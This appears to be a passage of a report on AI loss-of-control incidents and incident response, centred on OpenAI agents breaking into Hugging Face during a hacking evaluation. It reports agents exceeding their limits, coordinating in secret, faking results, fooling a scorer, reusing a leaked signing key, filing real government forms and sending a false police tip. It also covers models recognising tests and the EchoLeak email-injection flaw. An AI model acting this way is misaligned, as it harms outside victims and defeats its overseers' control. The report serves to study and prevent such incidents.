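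The argument depends mostly on the claim that lessons do not carry over. If they did, the first dangerous system would still allow no second try, but it would come after many useful rehearsals, much as an aircraft's first flight with passengers comes after years of test flights. The claims about overpowering everyone show how much is at stake, but whether developers fail depends on how much they learned from the rehearsals.

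Evidence on this claim is mixed. Researchers can already study some of the behaviour that Yudkowsky feared, because today's systems show it. OpenAI's agents broke their limits, worked together and faked the results of some commands. But Bengio and colleagues warn about "evaluation awareness", a model's ability to recognise a test. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, its developers will draw the wrong conclusion. Tests of an agent too weak to overpower its operators also cannot show how it would act if it were strong enough.

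Yudkowsky and Nate Soares repeated the argument, without softening it, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the central difficulty is the gap between the time before an AI could kill us all and the time after, and they want governments to stop the development of such AI.

### Will smaller failures come first?

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI models from human feedback, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try. But he thinks Yudkowsky conflates this with a different claim, that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so that weaker systems cause smaller failures first and researchers can use ordinary trial and error on those.

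If Christiano is right that AI progress will be gradual, people have less need to perfect every technical detail in advance and should focus more on building the capacity to steer governments and companies, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the debate. A Q&A from the Institute for Security and Technology also treats loss of control as incremental, and recommends systematic monitoring over rushed intervention during a crisis.

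Yudkowsky answers that progress may look smooth only in hindsight, once people know which quantity to plot, and that someone living through it may see no useful trend. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* goes further and predicts that a general AI able to do science will vastly outperform people immediately or very quickly. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* takes a middle view, in which AI improves gradually until it can do research on its own and then jumps to superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Plans that use AI systems as researchers to help defend against misaligned AI depend on a pause between those two stages, and developers might find it hard to stop there.

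The Hugging Face case supports Christiano's claim that smaller failures would come first. OpenAI staff saw parts of the problem three times before the break-in. Gradual progress gave them these chances to learn, but they mostly missed them and did not correct the agents' behaviour. Christiano had foreseen this difficulty, writing that developers can go on building without first solving alignment, and that this makes the institutional problem much harder. He did not think gradual progress made AI safe, and wrote in the same essay that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity.

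Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect smaller failures first. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that an organisation would not let a system make important decisions until it had behaved well in less important ones, so a system without common sense would fail early. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They regard deception, in which a system behaves well until it has enough power, as an engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine the inside of a model, and that better AI also improves the detection of deception.

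The break-in exposed a gap in this argument. The agents did the damage during an early test of the kind meant to catch bad behaviour. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) partly concede the point. They write that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

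They still defend what they call the continuity hypothesis. The agents' behaviour became widely known while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. Narayanan was still making the broader case in October, in *Intelligence Isn't Power*, an episode of Ezra Klein's podcast (Klein, 2026).

### Preparing society for failures

Another reply to the no-second-try argument is that society can adapt to AI capabilities. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Jamie Bernardi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability that has spread to a given extent. They distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an AI-assisted cyberattack on a hospital, for example, police could deter the attacker, the hospital could patch its software, and staff could restore patients' records from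 backups. Bernardi and colleagues argue that limiting who has a capability gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their main policy for similar reasons. They sort resilience measures into four groups and expect three of the groups to help whatever AI turns out to be like. Measures in those three include a free press, technical expertise in government, early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. The fourth group, which includes open model releases and competition among regulators, would help against ordinary risks but could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

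Kapoor and Narayanan contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping powerful AI in few hands. If most applications rely on the same few models, an attacker who finds one weakness can use it everywhere, as attackers did with computer worms on Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Nonproliferation is meant to prevent disaster, but it would worsen this problem of copies failing together. In their May 2026 essay, they add that strict limits gain little time, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

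According to the same essay, programs that automatically search for software flaws have outperformed people for years. Anyone could download them, but defenders made them part of ordinary security work. Before defences caught up, fifteen-year-olds brought down some of the largest shopping sites. Hospitals, schools and power grids could now face a similar period of vulnerability.

Resilience also needs governments that can legislate, pay for defences and work across agencies, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is not good at this. Restricting a few companies is easier and, they suggest, more satisfying. If a government rejected restrictions in favour of resilience and then failed to build it, it would have neither.

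Experts now put somewhat more emphasis on preparing for failures. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues made societal resilience a separate fourth pillar of their agenda, alongside risk assessment, safe development and control, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough. But they also warn that the risks spread irreversibly once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work).

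This warning complicates the case for open models. *Searching for (AI) Safety* (2024), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, applies Wildavsky's theory to AI and calls open-source AI a cornerstone of any safety strategy. Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious, but their readiness to change course would not help after a release, because nobody can recall the copies. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is therefore a decision to get right beforehand, by the first question of the sorting test, even if publishing most models is harmless.

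Adaptation helps least against an AI that people can no longer stop. Well-patched computers would give it fewer places to spread, and with more trained responders, people would be more likely to notice it early. Beyond that, remedies work only if somebody still has the power to apply them. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore want more investment in AI control, meaning technical limits and monitoring that work even if a model has the wrong goals. They are "cautiously optimistic" that control can keep pace with AI's abilities, but only with enough investment. They are closer to Yudkowsky on the need for action than they were in 2025, though they still reject the claim that nobody can learn in time.

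### Cotra's warning

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside researchers who investigated the break-in for METR and Redwood Research, thinks it may be the clearest warning of loss of control that people ever get. She explained to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the agents did sophisticated work over a long period to cheat, but seemed completely uninterested in hiding it from people. She expects this combination to disappear.

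Companies may start to train agents partly on human judgements of their work, which would make human reactions matter more to the agents. Even without this training, agents may come to treat people as a resource or an obstacle. An agent trying to avoid attention would have little reason to attack an outside company. It could run hidden copies of itself on its developer's computers, use up computing power and corrupt the training data of later models, and there might be no public investigation because there was no outside victim.

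Investigators might also understand less of what they found. Agents could tamper with more of the logs, or stop reasoning in English and use internal signals that people cannot read. Investigators would then have to ask another AI what had happened, and could not independently check its answer. Investigators have already come close to this. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the three researchers had six days to examine the agents' messages and 1,300 transcripts, and relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. The researchers do not believe that this agent deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

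*Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the incident, also warns that there may be no second warning before things get "quite bad". According to McKee, a UN-mandated panel more cautiously called the break-in an early warning of one route to loss of human control.

Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, argues that describing the agents as a civilisation or a conspiracy distracts from OpenAI's human failures and inadequate safeguards. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the word "rogue". They are right that dramatic words can shift blame from the company to the software. But Cotra's prediction requires only that concealment sometimes helps an agent score well and that training strengthens whatever scores well, regardless of what the agent feels.

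The test conditions also weaken the break-in as evidence about the products that customers use. Hendrix (2026), in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*, quotes OpenAI's statement that the models ran with "reduced cyber refusals", meaning that they were less likely to turn down hacking tasks. Ordinary versions might not have attacked anyone. The reduced refusals do less to explain the message board or the effort to fool the scorer, since an agent can do both without accepting a request to hack.

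Kapoor and Narayanan see the break-in as primarily a security problem, and say that known methods of control would have prevented it. Cotra calls only securing the tests a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. These views are compatible, because better barriers could have stopped the July agents but could still fail against their successors. Kapoor and Narayanan also say that the methods need to improve.

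Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with Cotra about what to conclude from the agents' failure to hide. They take it as evidence that trouble becomes visible early, while Cotra considers it temporary luck. The public record cannot settle the disagreement, because it contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. More incidents came to light in the weeks after the investigators' report, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on a software repository, so the break-in was not the last warning. Cotra's narrower claim, that later warnings will be less clear, is still unresolved. A developer could test part of this claim by staging violations, as it would to test a monitor, and measuring how many its investigators find as the agents improve.

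A warning is useful only if people respond to it. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* expresses the hope that this one will jolt politicians and the public into action, and Kapoor and Narayanan describe the reaction so far as fierce. It is too early to know whether companies will change much. Cotra expects many of her own proposals, such as outside checks on how companies train and monitor their models, to stop working once AI reaches superintelligence. She thinks a good system would at least detect when that had happened, so that society could decide whether to pause.

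### The risk from repeated incidents

Suppose that each incident of some serious kind, such as an agent escaping from its developer's limits, has a chance q of being unrecoverable. The chance of coming through one incident is 1 − q. If the incidents are independent, the chance of coming through ten is (1 − q)^10, so the chance that at least one of the ten ends in disaster is:

1 − (1 − q)^10

The chance of disaster over the ten incidents is about 10% if q is 1%, and 65% if q is 10%. The table adds two cases in which q changes from one incident to the next. All of these values of q are invented.

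| Chance that an incident is unrecoverable | Chance of disaster after 5 incidents | After 10 incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Always 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point each time | 14% | 43% |
| Starts at 10% and halves each time | 18% | 19% |

As long as q stays the same, learning from incidents only delays the disaster. Even if q is 1%, the total risk passes 50% at the 69th incident. If q rises with capability, as it would if stronger agents did more damage and hid it better, surviving the early incidents makes the later ones look safer than they are. In the third row, the first five incidents carry a total risk of 14%. Anyone who survives them then faces a 34% chance of disaster over the next five.

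The last row shows that if people halve q after every incident, the total risk levels off at about 19%. More than half of that comes from the first incident, before anyone has learned anything, so prevention has to keep the starting value of q low. After that, safety depends on whether corrections reduce q faster than growing capability raises it.

Nobody knows the real value of q. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probability estimates of AI catastrophe have no sound basis, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. They also point out that forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure. Surviving a run of incidents does not reveal q either. If q were 10%, people would still survive ten incidents about 35% of the time, and might wrongly conclude that the danger was small.

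The calculation also depends on sorting the incidents first. Counting thousands of wrong chatbot answers with a few escapes would make the average q tiny without making any escape safer. Incidents also may not be independent, because agents built on the same model can share a flaw, and one bad repair can leave that flaw in all of them.

The number of incidents matters as much as the risk in each. Cotra notes that the agents in the break-in were a very small share of those running at the leading AI companies. If companies run ten times as many agents and each is as likely to escape as before, escapes will be ten times as frequent. The next escape may then begin while investigators are still working on the last one, before anything has been fixed.

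## Detecting a failure, stopping it and deciding when to restart

The damage an escaped agent does depends largely on how soon somebody notices and what they do next. On 11 July, according to the timeline OpenAI published, its agents posted Hugging Face's credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first obtaining them. Few companies could get the right people on a call in that time. Responders have to notice the failure, judge how serious it is, stop it, preserve the evidence and later decide whether to restart. A company can settle in advance who makes each decision and by what rule, so that tired staff have less to work out during an incident.

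### What the US agencies recommend

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for this work. NIST writes technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency that also protects government systems, and CISA helps defend civilian networks. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's name for advanced AI, and the practices apply to agents that exist now.

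The agencies group the practices into five stages. The last column below applies each stage to the Hugging Face case.

| Stage | Practices | What this could have meant at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls. 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond. | Give agents no shared login, and rehearse stopping an evaluation |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Validate and secure the monitors. | Read the agents' reasoning during evaluations, and keep the monitoring tool's credentials out of their reach |
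| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence. 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity. | Read the old message board, and halt the run in June |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming. | Let a few agents attack the rebuilt package store before thousands could |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify government. 10. Share information publicly. | Know whom to call at Hugging Face |

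The practices cover what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and these compromise the limits its operator set or people's ability to oversee it. A control incident need not involve hacking or affect anyone outside the company. For example, an agent could cause one by making an unauthorised payment. Near misses count too, if the risk of a control incident was foreseeable or imminent.

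An NSA press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A company that used this wording might have ignored the message board that OpenAI's agents built in May, because the board had not yet harmed anyone. The guidance's definition is better for detecting precursors.

The agencies exclude actions that an attacker directed, for example by planting instructions in a web page for the agent to read. This distinction helps investigators, but responders often cannot make it in the first hour. Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it even after shutting them out. Responders should therefore stop the agent first and classify the event later.

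Much of the preparation is ordinary security work, such as giving agents access only to what they need and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. They recommend discarding infrastructure after one use and limiting communication between agents. Both measures would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave notes for one another in a shared store.

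On the organisational side, they call for severity scores, drills, channels for reports from outsiders, and partnerships with external auditors and evaluators. Robert Saul, who runs a team at Amazon's cloud business that helps customers with security incidents, gave similar advice at a NIST workshop in May. Saul (2026) recommends listing every account and key that an AI system can use, mapping where its data goes, and recording how it fails. He also recommends a decision tree that shows what staff can isolate without breaking the service, and the consequences of doing nothing.

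In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imagined incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two, the second of which tested a draft handbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Such an exercise can reveal that two teams each expected the other to call the victim, but not whether the stop button works. To test that, a developer also needs to halt some real runs without warning, preferably on a weekend.

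### Why automated alerts are not enough

Companies that run AI services usually monitor them in layers. Fast filters check inputs and outputs, slower software examines whatever the filters flag, and other programs review the logs periodically. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, argue that these layers are necessary but miss too much. They cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues (2025) of failures in generative-AI cloud services that customers were using, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

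The true share of incidents that monitors miss is probably higher, because the analysis could not count failures that nobody noticed. But the figure may not apply to agents under test. Customers of a cloud service complain when it gives bad answers, but an internal evaluation has no customers. The people who notice its failures are likely to be staff who happen to be looking, as in May, or outsiders whom the agents have reached.

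Developers also have to switch their monitors on. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had left its monitoring tools out of the July evaluation because it had underestimated the model. Developers run evaluations partly because they do not know what a new model can do, so it makes little sense to decide how closely to watch a test by guessing its result.

Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident are often spread over several organisations, so no single company sees them all. This is why the agencies give advice on inbound channels. If Hugging Face had sent its records to the main AI developers while it was still looking for the culprit, OpenAI's staff could have recognised the name of their server.

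For such a channel to work, outsiders must be able to find it, and someone with permission to search the company's network records must read the messages, including on weekends. The person reporting should not have to prove that an AI was responsible, since they usually cannot. Most messages will probably be mistaken, and checking them takes time from other work, but a developer whose agents have fooled its monitors may have no other way to find out.

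### Two delays in Anthropic's disclosures

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed several unintended actions its models had taken during testing. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them.

In one episode, a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. Models filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. In the other episode, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October.

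The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. Nearly all of that time passed between the event and its detection, and notification probably took another week or two. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about nine days to connect its agents to the break-in and then told Hugging Face the same day.

Slow detection calls for better monitoring, more frequent log reviews or a better channel for receiving reports. Notification is usually slow because a company has not decided who may contact outsiders, or because it wants to finish its own inquiry first. A developer should record both delays, because a company that measured only notification time could appear prompt even if it never looked for incidents.

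Slow detection matters even when each event does little harm. The visa forms were filed in two separate months, so anyone who noticed the first batch in May would have had time to prevent the second. Such events may be hard for a monitor to spot, because web-browsing agents normally submit forms and nothing crashes when they submit the wrong one. A simple rule that blocked test agents from submitting anything to a live website would have stopped the forms, and also the tip if it was sent through a website.

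### Judging severity

Staff use a severity score to decide how fast to act and whom to alert. The agencies ask each organisation to write its own criteria, and leave a common scoring system for future work. They mention two factors that affect severity: what the agent did without instruction, and how much it affected systems inside or outside the company.

It seems best to score the two factors separately and let the higher score decide the response. The message board in May had little effect on anyone, but the agents' coordination was a serious warning sign. The police tip took no technical skill, but a false accusation could send officers to an innocent person's door. If staff averaged the two scores, they would rate both events as moderate and might leave them until Monday.

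OpenAI is now writing escalation triggers that fit this approach, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs, and getting around another company's security. An attempt counts even if it fails. Under such a rule, the three outside connections that the rebuilt package store rejected on 6 July would have needed an explanation before the evaluations resumed.

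Early scores will often be wrong because responders see only part of what happened, as on 27 June. It is safer to score an event by the worst explanation that fits the facts and lower the score as evidence rules that explanation out.

### When to stop

Pausing has a price, and so does waiting. Let p be the probability that carrying on leads to harm, H the size of the harm and C the cost of the pause. A simple rule is to pause when

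p × H > C

or, equivalently, when p is greater than C ÷ H. If a pause costs $2 million and the harm would be $200 million, staff should pause whenever the probability of harm is above 1%. They should stop the run even if they are 98% sure that the alert is harmless.

The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change. All of these figures are invented.

| Situation | Pause when the probability of harm exceeds |
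|---|---|
| Pause costs $2 million, harm is $200 million | 1% |
| Pausing would prevent only half of the harm | 2% |
| The company counts only the $20 million of harm that falls on itself | 10% |
| Staff can pause one run for $100,000 instead of the whole evaluation | 0.05% |
| Harm is $20 billion | 0.01% |

The third row is a reason for outside rules. A company acting only in its own interest will wait too long to pause, because it bears all the losses from pausing while other people may bear most of the harm from waiting. The fourth row suggests making stops less disruptive. OpenAI is building tools that can halt evaluations by type of task, agent or workload, so that responders do not have to choose between stopping everything and stopping nothing.

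The rule depends on p, which nobody on call knows. An honest estimate might range from 0.1% to 10%, with the threshold somewhere in between. The rule also ignores the option of waiting for more information, which is sensible when events move slowly but much less so when agents can share stolen credentials within half an hour. Finally, it doesn't work for unrecoverable failures, because their harm can't be expressed in money. For those, a company should decide in advance which signs require a stop, however much the stop costs.

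### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted a rule that does not require estimating p. It aims for its monitoring software to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is detected, and the most severe alerts page them at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that a page is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

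Under the new rule, the on-call staff would need a reason to let the run continue, whereas in June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. On 19 July, the rule would have cut the wait between the alert and the first shutdowns from five and a half hours to about one hour, even if the notification had taken its full 30 minutes.

It is unclear from OpenAI's published description what counts as a false alarm. Under a loose definition, staff could have called the alert of 27 June false because it came from a hacking test, even though the scan really happened. That definition would let the same mistake happen again. Under a stricter definition, an alert would be false only if the agent had stayed within its limits.

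An agent can also do a lot in an hour. The agencies recommend a written policy that sets out the response to defined scenarios, and software that enforces it automatically. For example, a program could immediately freeze a run when an agent reaches an address outside its permitted list, and leave people to decide whether to resume it. OpenAI is working on similar software that would end an evaluation if staff do not respond to an alert within a short time.

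### Who may stop the work

A rule to pause does little good if the person on call is afraid to use it. OpenAI says that paged responders may end the relevant experiments, and that it will clarify who decides on pausing systems, isolating them and approving their return. The person on call should be able to stop a run without asking the researchers who want its results. They also need to know that a mistaken stop will not count against them. Otherwise they may let the run continue, because stopping it is certain to bring a complaint from a colleague, while the harm will probably not happen.

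Keeping one responder with this authority on shift at all times requires more than four full-time staff, before holidays and illness, because a week has 168 hours. OpenAI's rule involves three teams. Paging people at home takes fewer staff, but responders then spend some of the 30 minutes waking up, logging in and finding out what the experiment was for. If the same few engineers also handle ordinary outages, a serious outage could leave the team what Woods would call saturated, with nobody free to judge an agent's behaviour.

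A second strain is alarm fatigue, in which people who see many false alarms start to dismiss real ones. Sidhu and colleagues warn that catching incidents without overloading staff may get harder as systems grow. Suppose that a developer runs 10,000 agents a month and ten of them do something seriously wrong. If its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the others, staff will see about 100 false alarms along with the nine real ones.

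The staff then receive about 109 alerts a month, of which nine are real, so they will learn to expect that the next alert is probably false. Yet each alert has about an 8% chance of being real, well above the 1% threshold. If every real alert meant $200 million in harm, they should pause every time. With ten times as many agents, they would get about 36 alerts a day and would struggle to spend 30 minutes on each.

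A developer can reduce responders' workload by merging duplicate alerts, pausing individual runs automatically and hiring more people. Raising the monitor's threshold also reduces the number of alerts, but the monitor then misses some real problems. If staff dismiss most alerts in under a minute, that is a sign that they aren't really investigating them.

### Stopping everything and keeping the evidence

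Stopping an AI system can take much longer than deciding to stop it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of research models. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still running, with little traffic, and shut it down too.

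A full shutdown drill would expose gaps like the forgotten version. A company that can't list every copy of a model can't be sure it has stopped the model. Saul's inventory of accounts and keys would help, but a developer also needs an inventory of saved versions, including experimental ones that only a few researchers use.

Responders can easily destroy evidence while they clean up. Wiping an infected machine removes the intruder along with the traces of what it did, and ending a program erases whatever was only in its memory. Responders should copy the evidence first where they can do so safely, but if agents are still stealing credentials, stopping them has to come first. One way to do both is to cut an agent's network access and freeze it, then copy the evidence before shutting it down.

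Copying files before removing them can help investigators connect incidents. OpenAI's agents had left files on another company's storage service, and OpenAI preserved them as part of removing them from public view. Those files led OpenAI to connect its agents to the Hugging Face incident, which might have taken longer if staff had deleted everything that looked dangerous. OpenAI also moved the research model's saved versions into restricted storage, so it may still be possible to study why the model behaved as it did.

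According to Hoefer, the agencies want logs that agents cannot alter. Sidhu and colleagues add that investigators also need to know which safeguards the organisation had documented, what it had changed, and who approved the change. A responder can record much of this with little effort by writing down, at the time, what they knew and why they chose to stop or continue. The missing reasons for the advice of 27 June would have been more useful to outsiders than many pages of network logs. Logs of real users' conversations raise greater privacy problems than logs of internal tests.

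Responsibility for all this is less clear when one company makes a model and another runs it. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on the meeting in May where Saul spoke, which more than 400 people attended. It lists evidence collection and the division of work among developers, deployers and users as areas that need more attention.

### Restarting as a separate decision

People who have just repaired a system want to turn it back on, and often the repair itself becomes the argument for doing so. A restart condition sets a different test, by stating what somebody must show before the stopped system may resume. The agencies' seventh practice asks organisations to verify and strengthen containment first. That is necessary, but OpenAI's restart on 7 July failed partly because the company had repaired the container without changing what the agents were trying to do. A fuller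 set of conditions might look like this:

- Staff can explain how the agents got out, and testers have tried that route and similar ones on the repaired system.
- Staff know why the agents tried to get out, and have changed the task, the reward or the model accordingly.
- They have found and disabled whatever the agents left behind, including anything outside the company.
- Somebody who is not responsible for the deadline has approved the restart in writing, along with the signs that would trigger another stop.

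The condition about leftovers comes from another part of the July events. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in a part of the package store that anyone could read. The key let them forge administrator passes and regain control of the store without finding a new weakness. This would have worked whether or not the earlier agents were still running, so a search limited to active programs would have missed the danger.

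Conditions for restarting can also be too strict, because a long halt to evaluations leaves developers knowing less about the models they are still building. A company could resume in stages, starting with the least capable model and the tightest limits, to get some information without repeating the original risk.

OpenAI moved closer to this approach after July. It removed ExploitGym from its list of evaluations and blocked it from running. It now decides separately whether each type of work can resume, including less risky hacking tests, under conditions that cover network limits, the instructions models receive, monitoring and review. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the break-in and of the models derived from it.

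### The pause of Astra

Astra, the model OpenAI planned to release next, was the larger test of its approach. Astra came from the same family as the model whose agents found the signing key, but had different final training. On 7 August OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused activity related to Astra, according to *OpenAI因AI代理黑客事件暂停Astra模型训练* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news site 中财网. Three days later Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows down Astra development due to cybersecurity concerns* that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical cyber capabilities".

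"Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. At that level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place while it develops a model, as well as before it releases one. The pause was therefore based partly on Astra's capabilities, regardless of how it was likely to use them.

OpenAI announced its wider slowdown on 18 August. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Astra's training had by then been paused for more than two weeks. The pause would therefore have started before 7 August, so the two accounts may describe different parts of the work. The largest training run was to stay on hold until new safety rules were in place. OpenAI did not say when the slowdown had begun or when it expected to return to its normal pace, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI уповільнила розробку моделі Astra після інциденту зі зломом Hugging Face* (2026), which relays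 a report in the *Guardian*.

Altman said that no single event had led to the decision. Researchers had seen models improve faster than they expected, and several findings had shown varying degrees of misalignment. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that the company also shifted resources towards safety. It had frozen some research projects right after the break-in, then restored them one at a time under tighter controls. It required its strictest level of security for Astra, and much of the work on the model was still on hold in mid-August.

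OpenAI resumed, and Astra is now one of its public models. The company described the safeguards it wanted in place first, but does not seem to have published the evidence that persuaded it to resume in full. Its stated conditions mostly concerned equipment and procedure, such as stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring. A company can meet these without showing that the model has stopped trying to get around its limits.

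OpenAI also changed its rules while it was applying them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after Astra came close to the critical level. There were good reasons to do this, since Pachocki said some of the new protections went beyond what the framework required. But a company that revises its standard while a valuable product waits for approval could, even unintentionally, revise it to fit the product.

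OpenAI says that a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the remedies, as did its Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of the company's own safety leaders. The board committee is somewhat independent of the managers who set the release date. Pachocki said that the company planned to involve outside bodies in the revised framework. To judge a restart, those bodies will need to see, before the pause ends, the conditions for it and the test results, including those from any tests the model failed.

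## Investigating what happened

Staff cannot safely restart a system until they know why it failed. Investigators usually start by putting records and witnesses' accounts in chronological order to establish what happened. They then look for causes by asking what made each event possible and testing their answers against the evidence. Their findings depend on how far back they look and who controls the evidence.

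### One root cause or many

Many investigators look for a root cause, the single fault that set off everything else. In a common method, the "five whys", they start from the failure and keep asking why until they reach something that somebody can fix. The method is quick and works well for simple faults. Leveson objects that serious accidents rarely have only one root cause, and that naming one gives people a false sense of control.

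Her alternative is CAST, short for Causal Analysis based on System Theory. Investigators first map everything that was supposed to keep the system safe, from the equipment up through its operators and managers to the regulator. For each layer, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed reasonable at the time. They then look for problems that affected several layers, such as poor communication or standards that had slipped over the years.

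A fatal crash in March 2018 illustrates the difference. A Tesla on a motorway in Mountain View, California, with its Autopilot system steering, left its lane, sped up and hit a barrier at about 71 miles per hour, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the driver had probably been playing a game on his phone.

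An investigator using the five whys might say that the car hit the barrier because nobody corrected its steering, nobody corrected it because the driver wasn't watching, and he wasn't watching because of the game. The investigator would then name distraction as the root cause and recommend a sterner warning to drivers. Another investigator might start by asking why the car left its lane, find a weakness in the software and recommend an update. Both explanations are accurate, but they lead to different remedies and both stop early.

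The NTSB's findings cover several layers of control, although it did not present them as a CAST analysis. The last column below adds questions that a CAST investigator might ask next.

| Layer | What the NTSB found | What CAST would ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | He did not brake or steer | Why did he rely on Autopilot at a spot where, he had told his family, it had gone wrong before? |
| Autopilot | It steered out of the lane and gave no collision warning | What did the software treat as the lane? |
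| Tesla | It judged drivers' attention by their hands on the wheel, which was a poor measure | Who at Tesla knew this, and what would a better check have cost? |
| Highway department | It had not replaced a crash cushion damaged 11 days earlier | How was it supposed to learn of the damage? |
| Federal road-safety regulator | It mostly waited for problems to appear | What powers and information did it lack? |

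The NTSB concluded that the driver would most likely have survived if the highway department had replaced the cushion. An investigator following either chain of whys would have missed that finding.

CAST has drawbacks too. It takes longer, has no obvious stopping point, and can produce a long list of recommendations without showing which matter most. It also requires candid answers from senior managers, who may have commissioned the investigation. The five whys are usually enough for a wrong setting that harmed nobody.

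In the Hugging Face case, a search for one root cause could easily have ended at the package store, which is roughly where the July repair ended. Investigators using CAST would also ask why the sighting in May never reached the security team, and why executives let the tests go ahead without full monitoring.

### Sorting the causes of an agent's failure

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts this kind of thinking to AI agents and sorts causes into three groups. System factors are choices in training and design that stay the same wherever the agent is used. Contextual factors are specific to the task, such as an unclear request or a web page containing an attacker's instructions. Cognitive errors are the agent's failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The paper uses "cognitive" to describe an agent's observable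 behavior, without assuming that it thinks like a person.

They apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's email. Researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data even if the user did nothing. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it.

| Type of cause | In EchoLeak | Records that would help to test it |
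|---|---|---|
| System factor | The software around the model filtered out neither the instructions nor the leak | Design documents and a log of changes |
| Contextual factor | Copilot had access to an inbox that anyone could write to | The email, and a record of which tools the agent used |
| Cognitive error | The model mistook the hidden text for its user's request, or recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway | The model's written reasoning and its actions |

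The two explanations in the last row need different fixes. If the model could not tell the instructions apart, its developer should mark outside text more clearly. If it could, the developer has to change how the model behaves. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because Microsoft had not published the model's reasoning.

Ezell and colleagues therefore set out which records to keep. An incident report should give the exact version of the model and describe the tools it could use. Developers should keep fuller records for investigators who ask for them, including all inputs and outputs of the model and of each program around it. For the most serious incidents, investigators may need access to the model itself to recreate what happened.

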